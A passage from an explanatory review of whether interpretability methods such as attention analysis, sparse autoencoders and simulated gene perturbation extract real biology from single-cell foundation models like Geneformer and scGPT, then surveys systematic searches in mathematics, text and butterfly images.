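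The order of the network's layers may explain this instead. The starting score of 0.704 comes from layer 13, which was chosen in advance for the main test. If the silencing experiments also took their links from layer 13, silencing heads in later layers could not have changed those links, which would explain why silencing every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. Attention matches known regulation best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come after layer 13, while about 70% of randomly chosen heads come before it. The experiment may therefore be a weak test of whether Geneformer uses the regulatory heads.

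In scGPT, silencing heads did reduce how well the remaining attention matched known regulatory links, from a starting AUROC of about 0.8. Silencing the 20 best heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Silencing random sets of 20 lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, and the differences between the best heads and the random sets were within the variation between random sets. So there is no sign that scGPT's regulatory information is concentrated in a few heads.

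### What attention does encode

Attention did better at matching links biologists already know, which was the first question. The table shows AUROCs for several of Geneformer's layers, numbered from 0, measured against three databases: STRING for proteins that interact, TRRUST for transcription factors and their targets, and the Gene Ontology for genes in the same process. The figures come from Kendiukhov's supplement to the preprint.

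| Layer | Interacting proteins | Known regulation | Same process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.686 | 0.515 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.534 |
| 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 | 0.530 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 | 0.541 |
| 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 | 0.541 |
| Correlation (no model) | 0.562 | 0.649 | 0.513 |

Attention in the first layer is best at identifying proteins that interact, while later layers are generally better at identifying regulation. In layer 15, attention scores 0.10 higher than correlation on regulation. These patterns emerged in training even though the model was given no labels for either kind of relationship. The scores for genes in the same process are barely above chance.

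When Kendiukhov adjusted for the correlation between the two genes in each pair, 97% of the association between attention and known regulation remained, so co-expression explains little of it. But adjusting for expression statistics such as the genes' average activity removed most of the association. Attention's AUROC for known regulation fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while that of plain correlation fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Much of the association may therefore reflect which genes tend to be regulators or targets, rather than which regulator controls which target.

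These findings changed the paper's main claim. In the title of the February preprint, Kendiukhov wrote that attention captures co-expression and not a regulatory signal of its own. According to the supplement, attention also captures regulatory signals, but they are redundant with the simple statistics. The version published in July has a narrower title about predicting the effects of perturbations.

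Even an AUROC of 0.75 is of little use for finding new links, because true links are so rare. The test on known regulation had 175 of them among about two million pairs, and none was among the 1,000 pairs with the highest attention in any layer examined. A biologist would therefore have had no known link among those 1,000 pairs to suggest that the others were worth testing.

TRRUST is far from complete, so some of the 1,000 pairs may be real links that nobody has recorded. The database can also be a poor match for the cells under study. On brain tissue, attention scored 0.524 against known links, while GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two programs designed to infer gene networks, scored 0.523 and 0.526. All three scores are close to chance, so the database may be as much of a problem there as the model.

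Kendiukhov also proposes sorting cells into five to seven groups of similar cells, scoring the links within each group and keeping each link's highest score, because mixing different kinds of cell can hide a link that exists in only one of them. The method recovered up to 1.85 times as many known links by one measure. But the algorithm as published uses correlations to score links within each group, so it is unclear how much of the gain has to do with attention.

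### An atlas of features

Attention weights are only one part of a model, so the regulatory information could be elsewhere in it. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every layer of both models. This gave 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five databases of biological knowledge. Features that tend to be active together formed groups with recognisable themes. In Geneformer's first layer these included cell division, metabolism and immune signalling, while layer 11 had broader themes such as how cells specialise. Silencing a feature in layer 11 usually affected predictions for the genes in its label more than for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36 across 50 features. In scGPT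 the ratio was 0.98, so the labels didn't predict which genes would be affected more. Kendiukhov suggests this is because the original gene activity values had been lost, so the test gave every gene the same value.

The matches are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A feature counted as matched if its 20 most strongly activating genes overlapped significantly with any one of many database entries. Genes in the same pathway are often co-expressed, so a model that had learned only co-expression would produce many matched features. The study also lacks a comparison with a randomised model, which Heap and colleagues' work on language models shows is needed.

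The test for gene regulation used 100 genes whose activity a laboratory had reduced. For 92 of them, the reduction changed at least one Geneformer feature, so the model's internal activity responds to the change in the cell. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets, but the changed features matched those targets for only 3 of the 48. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 matches.

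The first SAEs were trained only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. The number of matching factors rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three was among them. This looks more like chance than a weak but real signal.

The evidence doesn't establish Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs. Each experiment used only 20 cells per gene and changed two or three features on average, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets. Both sets of SAEs also had the same design, and SAEs with a different design might have found features that these missed.

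### Independent tests and other methods

Both studies have the same author, so evidence from other groups is important. *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) cites earlier work in which gene networks inferred from attention or simulated perturbation sometimes did no better than random guessing. It argues that the models may still contain regulatory knowledge that these methods fail to extract, and proposes a benchmark to test whether such knowledge carries over to new datasets.

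*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a 2026 study of gene activity in blood, found that the genes that received the most attention tended to be the ones the model's predictions depended on least, with a correlation as low as −0.57. Attention may have reflected a technical property of the samples, such as how much RNA they yielded. The dataset was small and the model was a different kind from Geneformer and scGPT, but the result supports the general warning that attention does not measure importance.

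Simulated cells could settle some of the doubts about the evidence, because their true network is known. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses them to test scGPT and compares the trained model with versions that have random weights. Using simulated cells avoids relying on incomplete databases, and the random-weight versions provide the comparison missing from the atlas.

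Others are trying to get better gene networks out of the models. *scPRINT* was trained on 50 million cells and designed for inferring gene networks. Its developers compared it with Geneformer by averaging all of Geneformer's heads, which may put Geneformer at a disadvantage because its heads differ a lot. In Kendiukhov's tests, the five best heads scored 0.70 to 0.75 on known regulatory links, while the average head scored 0.58. However, picking the best heads requires known links, and those heads then need testing on links that weren't used to pick them.

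*Prediction of gene regulatory connections with joint single-cell foundation models* uses a classifier, rather than attention weights, to find regulatory links. Its system, scRegNet, combines a foundation model's gene representations with a network of known links and trains the classifier to predict missing ones. This may be more useful to biologists, but the new links are the classifier's predictions and are not read directly from the foundation model. Such a classifier can also do well by learning which transcription factors have many recorded targets, so it needs to beat a baseline that only counts each factor's targets.

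Neither Geneformer's nor scGPT's builders seem to have published a reply to Kendiukhov. But an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models* suggests that attention is not central to the case for Geneformer. When asked about Geneformer's major discoveries, Christina Theodoris listed several kinds of prediction about gene networks. Theodoris singled out one new discovery, a transcription factor that heart muscle cells need to contract with normal force. The team found it by simulating the deletion of genes and then tested it in the laboratory.

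## Do simulated gene changes find real disease genes?

Theodoris and colleagues identified the heart transcription factor TEAD4 by in silico perturbation, which simulates gene changes in Geneformer's input. They tested five genes chosen this way in laboratory-grown heart tissue, and three had the predicted effect. They tested no randomly chosen genes for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of this result is due to the model. In later benchmarks of a different kind of prediction, Geneformer and similar models did no better than very simple formulas.

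### From a ranked list to a predicted target

The first Geneformer reads up to 2,048 of a cell's ranked genes. It represents each gene with 256 numbers that depend on the other genes in the list, and represents the cell with the average of these numbers over all the genes. Researchers delete a gene from the list, or move it to the front to simulate activating it, and run the model again.

The size of the resulting shift suggests how much a gene matters to the cell, but finding disease genes also requires knowing whether the shift is toward or away from disease. Theodoris and colleagues therefore trained Geneformer further on 93,589 heart muscle cells. These came from 9 people whose hearts were not failing, 11 with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which thickens the heart muscle, and 9 with dilated cardiomyopathy, which stretches and weakens it. The model then classified cells from 10 other people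 with 90% accuracy.

Each condition now has its own region among the representations. If h is a typical healthy position, u a diseased cell and v the same cell after the simulated change, the shift towards health is the gain in cosine similarity to the healthy position:

shift = cos(v, h) − cos(u, h)

Suppose each state is described by two numbers instead of 256, with the healthy state at h = (1, 0) and the cell at u = (0.6, 0.8). Deleting gene A moves the cell to (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the healthy state rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a shift of 0.2. Deleting gene B moves it to (0.28, 0.96), so the similarity falls to 0.28, a shift of −0.32. Gene A becomes a candidate for treatment. The team averaged such shifts over many cells and compared them with the shifts from simulated deletions of random genes.

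The calculation can't separate causes of a disease from its consequences. If a disease raises a gene's activity, deleting that gene will tend to make the cell look healthier, whether or not the gene does any harm. According to *Mouse-Geneformer*, both the human and mouse models predicted that deleting the gene NPPB would move heart attack cells towards normal. But NPPB encodes a hormone that strained hearts release, and doctors measure it to detect heart failure. The hormone eases the load on the heart, so blocking it would probably be a bad treatment.

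Many candidates may be genes of this kind. The genes that the simulation linked to each cardiomyopathy overlapped significantly with those whose activity differs between diseased and healthy hearts, so simply comparing gene activity would also have found some of them.

Other checks suggest that the simulation picks up more than this. Deleting GATA4, a gene behind some congenital heart defects, affected the genes that its protein controls directly more than those it controls indirectly. Deleting it together with its partner TBX5 affected their shared targets more than the two separate deletions added together. Biologists already knew these links, so the results support the method but are not new findings.

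### Five genes in the laboratory

To find TEAD4, Theodoris and colleagues used Geneformer without extra training. They simulated deleting genes one at a time in fetal heart muscle cells and ranked the genes by how much each deletion changed the model's representation of the cell. The top 25 included FOXM1, already known to regulate the developing heart, and TEAD4, which they call entirely novel. When they used CRISPR to disable TEAD4 in small pieces of heart tissue grown from stem cells, the tissue contracted with less force per unit area.

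Calling TEAD4 "entirely novel" is too strong. It had appeared in studies of heart muscle since the late 1990s under its older name, RTEF-1, and mice engineered to overproduce it had developed faulty electrical conduction in the heart. The new experimental finding is that human heart tissue contracts more weakly without TEAD4, but disabling many other genes active in heart muscle would probably weaken it too.

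The search for treatments is a harder test because few genes should improve a diseased heart when disabled. The team first simulated the onset of disease and found 447 genes whose loss moved healthy cells towards hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 478 whose loss moved them towards the dilated form. They then ran the simulation in the other direction, from patients' cells towards healthy ones. This gave 104 candidate targets for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, but the laboratory tests all concerned the dilated form. The team disabled four candidate genes in tissue with a shortened copy of the titin gene, the leading cause of dilated cardiomyopathy.

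| Gene disabled | Predicted effect | Edited tissues | Control tissues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAD4 | Harms healthy tissue | 11 | 12 | Weaker contraction |
| PLN | Helps diseased tissue | 22 | 22 | Stronger contraction |
| GSN | Helps diseased tissue | 7 | 22 | Stronger contraction |
| ESRRG | Helps diseased tissue | 9 | 22 | No improvement reported |
| HMGB1 | Helps diseased tissue | 11 | 22 | No improvement reported |

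Two of the four proposed treatments therefore worked. With so few genes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. How impressive it is depends on how often a randomly chosen gene would help. If 5% of genes would, the chance of two or more successes among four random picks is

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 1.4%

If 30% would, the chance is 35%. The control treatment rules out an effect of the procedure itself but doesn't show how often disabling some other gene would have helped. People also chose which candidates to test and may have favoured genes that already looked promising.

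Of the two successes, PLN had the larger sample size but was the less original target. It encodes phospholamban, a protein that slows the pump heart muscle cells use to clear calcium between beats. In 1999 researchers had reported that removing phospholamban prevented heart failure in a mouse model of dilated cardiomyopathy. GSN encodes gelsolin, and a 2009 study had found that mice without it coped better after a heart attack. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Theodoris describes the treatment targets as novel, but PLN can be novel at most as a target for this particular titin mutation. The model ranked a good target highly, but a cardiologist could have proposed the same one.

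Later descriptions of the work go further than the laboratory results. Young (2026), in *Christina V. Theodoris*, a profile in *Scientific American*, writes that the model identified genes that could restore diseased heart cells to a healthier state when activated or deleted. The laboratory only disabled genes and measured how strongly the tissue contracted, while activation was tested only in the simulation.

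### Simple formulas against large models

Five genes are too few to show how well a model predicts in general. To find that out, researchers have the model predict the results of experiments in which a laboratory turned hundreds of genes up or down and measured how every other gene responded. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other networks in this way.

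In the first test, a laboratory had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The team compared them with a formula that adds up the separate effects of the two genes:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A turned up and 5.5 with B turned up, the formula adds the two increases to 5 and predicts 6.5 for the pair. The formula uses no data on pairs, but all seven models had substantially larger errors.

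By design, the formula misses every case where two genes together have an unexpected effect. These made up 5,035 of a possible 124,000 cases. A large model ought to be most useful for them, but none of the models identified them better than a baseline that predicts no change.

The second test used genes that the models had never seen altered. One baseline predicts the average response across the training experiments, whichever gene the laboratory changed. The other is a linear model,

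y = g·W·p + b

in which b is that average for the gene being measured, g is a short list of numbers describing that gene, p is a similar list for the altered gene, and the table W holds the fitted weights. None of the networks in this test consistently beat either baseline.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model the gene descriptions that scGPT had learned from its 33 million cells. This version beat the average, but it did not consistently beat the linear model that had learned everything from the training experiments. The best method took its description of the altered genes from experiments on a different cell line. Data from experiments that changed genes therefore helped much more than data from millions of undisturbed cells. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) is consistent with this, since its model learned from pooled perturbation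 experiments and outperformed Geneformer and scGPT.

Other groups have reached similar results. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* (*BMC Genomics*, 2025) tested scGPT and scFoundation on four datasets. Predicting the average of the training samples generally beat both models, and standard machine-learning methods that used existing biological knowledge beat them by a wide margin. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found a simple baseline that outperformed the best networks. *PertEval-scFM* (Wenteler and colleagues, 2025) used the models' representations without further training and found limited improvement over simple baselines, especially when the test data differed from the training data. A 2025 evaluation in *Genome Biology* found that, without further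 training, Geneformer and scGPT often separated cell types less well than simpler methods.

Some features of the test may have put Geneformer at a disadvantage. It ranks genes instead of predicting amounts, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to add a linear model to translate its representations into gene activity. All their data came from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's builders had left out of its training because such cells carry many mutations. They also used default settings where possible, although Theodoris had warned in the 2024 interview that settings can determine whether a model learns anything. However, the team asked the developers of every model to review the code. The only correction on record, from the developers of a model called CPA, made the results worse.

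### Why the average is so hard to beat

Cells respond to many different disruptions in much the same way, for example by activating stress genes. *CellxPert* (2026) explains that this inflates scores, because most of a model's score comes from reproducing the response that all the experiments share.

Suppose four genes change by 2, 1, −1 and 0 on average across experiments, and by 2, 1, −1 and 1 when one particular gene is turned down. A model that always predicts the average has a correlation of 0.92 with the true result, although it misses the change in the fourth gene, which is the only effect specific to this experiment. Subtracting the average from both the prediction and the true result leaves a prediction of 0 for every gene, so the model gets no credit.

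*Systema*, a 2025 benchmark covering ten datasets, makes this kind of correction. It found that simple averages did about as well as established prediction methods under the usual scoring. The *BMC Genomics* comparison found that the experiments in popular datasets differ too little from one another to test any model well.

The choice of measure can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that some measures give high scores to predictions that are uninformative averages. *scDEBART*, presented at a 2026 conference, instead attributes poor results to training models to predict how active each gene is rather than how much its activity changes. Single-cell measurements miss a lot of RNA, so small errors in the predicted activity can obscure the change. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks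 on which foundation models outperform the baselines, and considers the question open.

### Accuracy and hit rate

*PerturBench* (2024) notes that a common use of these models is to rank possible interventions by a desired effect. A biologist looking for a treatment can use such a ranking without knowing how every gene responds to every change. The average baseline can't produce this ranking because it predicts the same response whichever gene is changed. A model with a larger average error than the baseline could still put useful genes near the top.

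Suppose disabling 200 of 20,000 genes would help a diseased cell. A laboratory that tests 50 genes at random can expect 0.5 successes. If it tests the model's top 50 and five work, 90% of the predictions have failed, but the search is ten times as efficient as random testing. To show this improvement, the laboratory has to report its failures and know the success rate for random genes. It should also test the top 50 genes from an ordinary comparison of diseased and healthy cells, because that is what a biologist without Geneformer would use. No one seems to have published this comparison for Geneformer's disease targets.

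The closest result comes from the preprint *Closing the loop* (2025), which trained the model further on real perturbation experiments before using it to make new predictions. Theodoris had described this plan in the interview as a way to use laboratory results to correct the model's mistakes. In a test on the activation of T cells, a type of immune cell, the share of positive predictions that were correct tripled. Since that share can't exceed 100%, at least two thirds of the genes the original model proposed in this test were wrong.

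The same preprint applied the improved model to a rare inherited blood disorder caused by mutations in the gene RUNX1. It names two therapeutic targets (the protein mTOR and a signalling route involving CD74 and MIF) and two other pathways. Biologists have studied all four extensively in other diseases, so any discovery would be their role in this one.

Many other teams now use Geneformer's simulation as one step among several. *Geneformer-guided multiomics integration identifies Pbx1 as a network hub*, a 2026 study of ageing blood stem cells, combines the simulation with other kinds of data, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. *Identification and experimental validation of CCL26 as a core comorbid gene* applies the simulation to genes that other methods had already selected for eczema and asthma.

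A few papers treat the simulation as if it were an experiment. *Identification of diagnostic biomarkers for neonatal necrotizing enterocolitis via machine learning screening* (2026) studies a dangerous bowel disease of newborns, and its full title calls a simulated knockout "validation". The researchers trained Geneformer on cells from seven babies to recognise the disease, and ran the simulation on the same dataset. In the model, removing the genes makes the cells look less diseased, which is a prediction that still needs a laboratory test. *Reversing the pipeline*, a 2026 review of heart research, recommends that the use of such models remain "cautious and hypothesis-generating".

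### A model that beats the average

Simple methods remained competitive in 2026. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, published in July, covers the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on others. But on 1 December, Google DeepMind and its collaborators reported a general-purpose model that clearly beats predicting the average response.

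Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained a language model on 564 million cells and then on 15,905 interventions, including drugs and genetic changes. CellGemma learns to predict how each response differs from the average, so reproducing what all the experiments share doesn't improve its score. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can score. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covered a similar range of tasks.

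The team also made predictions and then tested some of them in the laboratory. Some thyroid cancers carry little of a surface protein called GPNMB, which makes them hard for engineered immune cells to find. To find ways of raising GPNMB, the researchers simulated the effects of 15,000 compounds and of turning down each gene in the genome. Some of the chosen compounds raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, although the effects varied between cell lines. None of these compounds had appeared in the training or evaluation data.

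This is better evidence of useful prediction than two successes out of four, but to assess the hit rate we would again need to know how many predictions failed and how randomly chosen compounds perform. CellGemma's successes also come from its outputs, which predict gene activity directly, so nobody has to interpret changes in its internal representations.

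## What share of findings survives when the search is systematic?

The knot theorem, the spacing rule for Nanog and the experiment on TEAD4 were published because they worked. Researchers who search a trained network and find nothing rarely write a paper about it, so the success rate can't be calculated from published successes alone. Ten published successes could come from ten teams that searched or from 200.

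The chess study reported how many candidate concepts it rejected, which is unusual. Only about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters. A few other projects have also worked through a whole set of problems or hypotheses and recorded the failures.

### Five problems for an AI agent

Zeng and colleagues built PatternMiner to automate the kind of search that led to the knot theorem. A language-model agent receives a broad mathematical question, generates examples with mathematical software and trains a small model on them. The agent then examines the model for patterns, turns them into a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. It uses any counterexamples to improve the conjecture or to train another model, and it can attempt a proof at any point.

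The team ran PatternMiner on five problems from a list that the mathematician Richard Stanley published in 2000, and reported on all five. The problems concern numbers that mathematicians know or suspect are never negative.

| Problem | Sessions | New results | Rediscoveries | Refuted conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | 61 | A limit on projection tests, a positivity inequality, a limit on simple selection rules | Two conditions that force a constant to be zero | None listed |
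| Kronecker coefficients | 17 | None | Murnaghan's inequalities, Rosas's upper bounds | An extension of Murnaghan's inequalities |
| Character-table row sums | 33 | A formula and an algorithm for one family | Formulas for "hook" shapes | A learned rule for cancelling negative terms |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients | 62 | Three restrictions on how combinatorial invariance could fail at length 13 | Invariance up to length 12 | None listed |
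| Monomial immanants | 32 | Positivity for a larger family of shapes | None | None listed |

Over 205 sessions, the agent produced eight new theorems and propositions, with proofs, and six results that mathematicians already knew. Four of the five problems led to new results, but none of the results fully answers Stanley's original question. The last column leaves out ideas the agent dropped.

### How much did the trained models contribute?

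The small models led mostly to the rediscoveries. In the simplest case, a Schubert structure constant counts the ways to choose a point and a line through it in a plane, subject to conditions. If the point must lie on two given lines and the line through it must pass through another given point, there is one solution, so the constant is 1. If the point must lie on three given lines, there is normally no solution, so the constant is 0. Transformers trained on such problems suggested a classical condition that every non-zero constant must meet. For the Kronecker coefficients, the inputs that mattered most to a set of decision trees pointed to Murnaghan's inequalities.

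Finding the Schubert conditions may not have required a model. The team recovered them by repeating the search directly on the data, without any model's predictions. The comparison favors this simpler method, though, because the direct search used 37 features developed during the earlier work.

Most of the new theorems came from computation and algebra. For the Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients, the two best decision rules classified 30 of 33 terms correctly, but both failed on a pair held out of training. The agent then derived its restrictions by other means. For the row sums, a learned rule was meant to pair each negative term with a different positive one. On held-out cases it produced five clashes, compared with a median of four for rules with random weights. For the immanants, a classifier got all 279 ordinary test cases right but none of the 15 chosen to be difficult, and it played no part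 in the proof.

Model training had a more plausible role in the theorem about projection tests. Such a test keeps only some of the dimensions in a Schubert problem, and if the reduced problem has no solution, the constant must be zero. The agent searched for zeros that the known conditions missed and found examples that needed five, six and then seven dimensions. It kept looking for larger examples until the researchers told it to seek a construction for every size. The theorem shows that no fixed number of dimensions is enough to detect every zero.

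The team also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a Schubert model and looked for the single feature that best identified zeros. Its AUROC was 0.9854. The best of 1,024 random projections, each a random mixture of the same internal activity, scored 0.9855. The activity evidently contains the information, but the SAE didn't isolate it any better than the random projections did.

The best evidence for interpretation is a comparison of two agents, each given an hour to write a rule for choosing a valid swap in a Schubert problem. Both saw a trained model's answers, but only one also saw how the answers changed when the team replaced the output of individual attention heads. That agent's rule solved 214 of 249 unseen pairs of problems, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule. Each agent had only one session, so the difference could be luck. The better rule also used descent cycling, an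 existing mathematical technique that the other agent could have tried without seeing inside the model.

### 141 hypotheses about single-cell models

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) kept a fuller record of failures. The study averages scGPT's internal representation of each gene over many cells, giving the gene a position in a high-dimensional space. It then tests hypotheses about the geometry of these positions, such as whether genes form loops or whether transcription factors lie near their targets. Some of the tests also compare scGPT with Geneformer.

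An AI system proposed and tested the hypotheses over 52 rounds. In each round, one part of the system reviewed all earlier results and suggested two to four new hypotheses, and another part wrote and ran the experiments. The tests used one set of immune cells and two sets of lung cells.

The weakest control shuffled the numbers that describe the genes, which destroys any geometry. Other controls shuffled the labels that mark known regulatory links, or rewired the network of neighbouring genes without changing how many neighbours each gene had. A stricter control compared regulatory pairs only with pairs that were about equally co-expressed. In the strictest audit, a result had to beat every type of control.

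| Stage | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|
| Tested | 141 |
| Result at least in the expected direction | about 40 |
| Beat its main control | about 27 |
| Beat all the controls at once | fewer than 15 |

About 70 of the others were clearly negative and 30 were inconclusive. If all 141 hypotheses had been false, about seven would still have passed at a 5% error rate, so the 27 probably include some real patterns. The final figure is harder to check because Kendiukhov does not list which of the 27 survived. The detailed results for the strictest audit cover one combined experiment, in which three of nine groups of tests passed.

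At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under strict controls. One measure of curvature raised the AUROC for predicting regulatory links in all 24 tests, by an average of 0.079, but did not beat the controls in any of the six groups. Loops among the genes were significant in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers in one set of lung cells when compared with shuffled data, but in none of 24 tests when compared with rewired networks.

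The strongest surviving finding linked clusters of genes to whether transcription factors activate or repress them. It raised the AUROC by 0.094 and passed every test. But the activation and repression labels come from a database, so the finding shows that scGPT's geometry fits known regulation rather than revealing an unknown link. Adding more database information raised the gain to 0.134, but none of the nine groups then beat the controls, so selecting by effect size alone would have favored the version that failed.

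Kendiukhov considers the similarity between scGPT's and Geneformer's geometry the best sign of real biology. It is good evidence that the geometry is not specific to one model. But both models could have learned the same co-expression patterns, so the similarity is only weak evidence about which genes control which.

### Hypotheses from headlines, reviews and speeches

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that searches text for traits that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the embeddings into features, a regression selects the features that best predict the outcome, and another language model describes each selected feature in words.

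The description becomes the hypothesis, so it has to predict the outcome too. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a trait. Movva and colleagues prove that

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / q

Precision and recall measure how well the description matches the feature. The number q is the smaller of two shares, the share of texts that lack the described trait and the share in which the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines and its description has precision and recall of 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. If headlines in which the feature is active win 20 percentage points more often than others, headlines that fit the description must win at least 9 points more often than those that don't.

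The team generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model then checked new texts for each described trait, without using the SAE. After correction for the number of tests, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise tended to get more clicks, while those with a question for the reader tended to get fewer.

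These effects are modest. The surprise hypothesis alone had an AUROC of 0.56, and all 20 headline hypotheses together reached 0.69. Upworthy showed readers one of the two headlines at random, so differences in clicks beyond chance come from the headlines. But two headlines can differ in many ways, and the described trait may not be the one that affected clicks.

To judge novelty, Movva and colleagues tested whether their hypotheses still predicted the outcome after controlling for earlier findings. In a longer run on the speeches, they generated 100 hypotheses. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained so after adjustment for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. All 15 significant headline hypotheses remained significant after adjustment for five earlier findings.

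This test shows that a hypothesis adds information to a particular list, not that it was previously unknown. The significant hypotheses about Congress include Republicans discussing illegal immigration and Democrats criticising tax breaks for the wealthy, which would surprise few people who follow American politics. Some of the hypotheses about headlines usefully refine earlier work, which had found that negative words attract clicks. The new hypotheses identify embarrassing situations and offensive behaviour in particular.

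Confounders remain a problem, since a party may use certain language only because it talks more about a certain subject. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that feature selection can account for such factors. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines generating many hypotheses with statistical tests designed for long lists of them.

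### Known traits in fish and butterflies

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs could find known biological traits in photographs of animals. They trained the SAEs on the internal activity of DINOv3, a general image model, without trait labels.

In photographs of fish, 7 of the 10 labelled body parts had a matching feature, by a fairly lenient standard. The matches were worse for parts that cover little of the photographs. The choice of image model also made a large difference. On everyday scenes, the best SAE design found 58% of the labelled kinds of object with DINOv3 but only 9% with another model.

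The butterfly test was closer to real research. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are separate species whose local forms mimic each other's wing patterns. For three pairs of mimics, Beattie and colleagues ranked features by

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

so a feature that separates the two perfectly scores 1 and one that does no better than guessing scores 0. A co-author who specialises in these butterflies examined the top five features for each pair. Between three and five of them corresponded to known distinguishing traits, such as the fringe of the hindwing, and the top feature always did. The specialist rated only the highest-ranked features, so there is no comparison with arbitrary ones.

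Beattie and colleagues claim no new biological discovery, but one feature exposed a labelling error in the data. The supposed *melpomene* that activated it most strongly was actually an *erato*.

### Are sparse autoencoders better at finding unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues use the text results to defend SAEs against disappointing tests, after which an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority. In those tests, researchers already had a concept and wanted to detect it or make a language model write about it. An SAE only approximates the activity it was trained on, so it can't contain more information about the concept than that activity does. A classifier trained on the original activity therefore has an advantage. In one test with 500 concepts, prompting a language model beat SAEs at both tasks.

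Researchers searching for unknown concepts can't describe them in a prompt or provide labelled examples to train a classifier, but an SAE can still suggest candidates. Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features do less harm in this kind of search. If a feature suggests that surprise attracts clicks, for example, researchers can label every headline for surprise instead of relying on the feature.

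The comparison with other methods on text supports using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Movva and colleagues also got worse hypotheses when they skipped the SAE and interpreted the numbers in the embeddings directly. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and later experiments confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features to find differences between chatbots' answers. The traits it lists range from polite offers of further help to garbled characters, so a concept that nobody specified in advance may still be trivial.

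But checking hypotheses later can only remove false candidates, and can't recover findings that the SAE missed. The weak results for small fish parts suggest that these omissions matter, as does the test on artificial activity in which most SAE designs missed nearly all the rare features. Checking is also easier for headlines, because the clicks are already on record, whereas testing a proposed binding site in a protein requires a laboratory.

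The random projections in PatternMiner did as well as the SAE, but that test used a property the researchers already knew, so it fits Peng and colleagues' account. A fairer test would use random projections for the whole process of selecting, describing and testing unknown concepts. The same five people wrote the position paper and the main study behind it. The competing methods relied on language models from 2024, and a current model might propose better hypotheses without an SAE.

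### What the rates mean for other fields

The rates can't be averaged because each study counted something different as a success. For text, it was a prediction that held on new examples, and for genes, it was a match with known regulation that beat the controls. In the butterfly test, only rediscoveries counted, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the method can find anything new.

The rates also depend on who proposes the candidates and how many they propose. On the speeches, 15 of the 20 hypotheses from the short run were significant, but only 33 of the 100 from the long run were, presumably because a longer list includes weaker candidates. Kendiukhov's AI system built many of its later hypotheses on earlier successes, so the 141 attempts are not independent, and a different system might have had a much higher or lower rate.

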